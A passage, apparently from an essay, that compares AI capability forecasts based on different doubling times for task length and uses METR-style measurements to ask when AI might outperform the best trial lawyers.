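| 1 year | 270 hours | 89 hours | 3 |
| 2 years | 2,700 hours | 290 hours | 9 |
| 5 years | 2.8 million hours | 10,300 hours | 270 |

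Two forecasters start from the same measurement but assume different doubling times for the length of task an AI can complete. Both doubling times have some support in the data. After a year, both forecasters expect an AI that can do several weeks of work. After five years, one expects it to complete projects that would take a person 1,400 working years, while the other expects projects that would take five working years. The gap between the forecasts roughly triples each year.

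The date on which AI will pass a fixed mark is less uncertain than what AI will be able to do in a given year. The two doubling times give dates only 21 months apart for AI reaching 2,000 hours. But nobody knows what mark on this scale, if any, corresponds to beating the best trial lawyer. If it were 2,000 hours, the dates would be 2028 and 2030. If it were a million hours, they would be 2031 and 2035. If the best lawyers' skill comes from something that METR's tasks don't measure, the formula gives no date.

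A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about AI's performance in drafting and document review over the next year or two, because the tests resemble the work. Forecasts of when AI will outperform the best human advocates should spread their probability over many years. This applies to sceptics too, because being sure that lawyers are safe until 2060 means predicting much further ahead than being sure they will lose in 2028.
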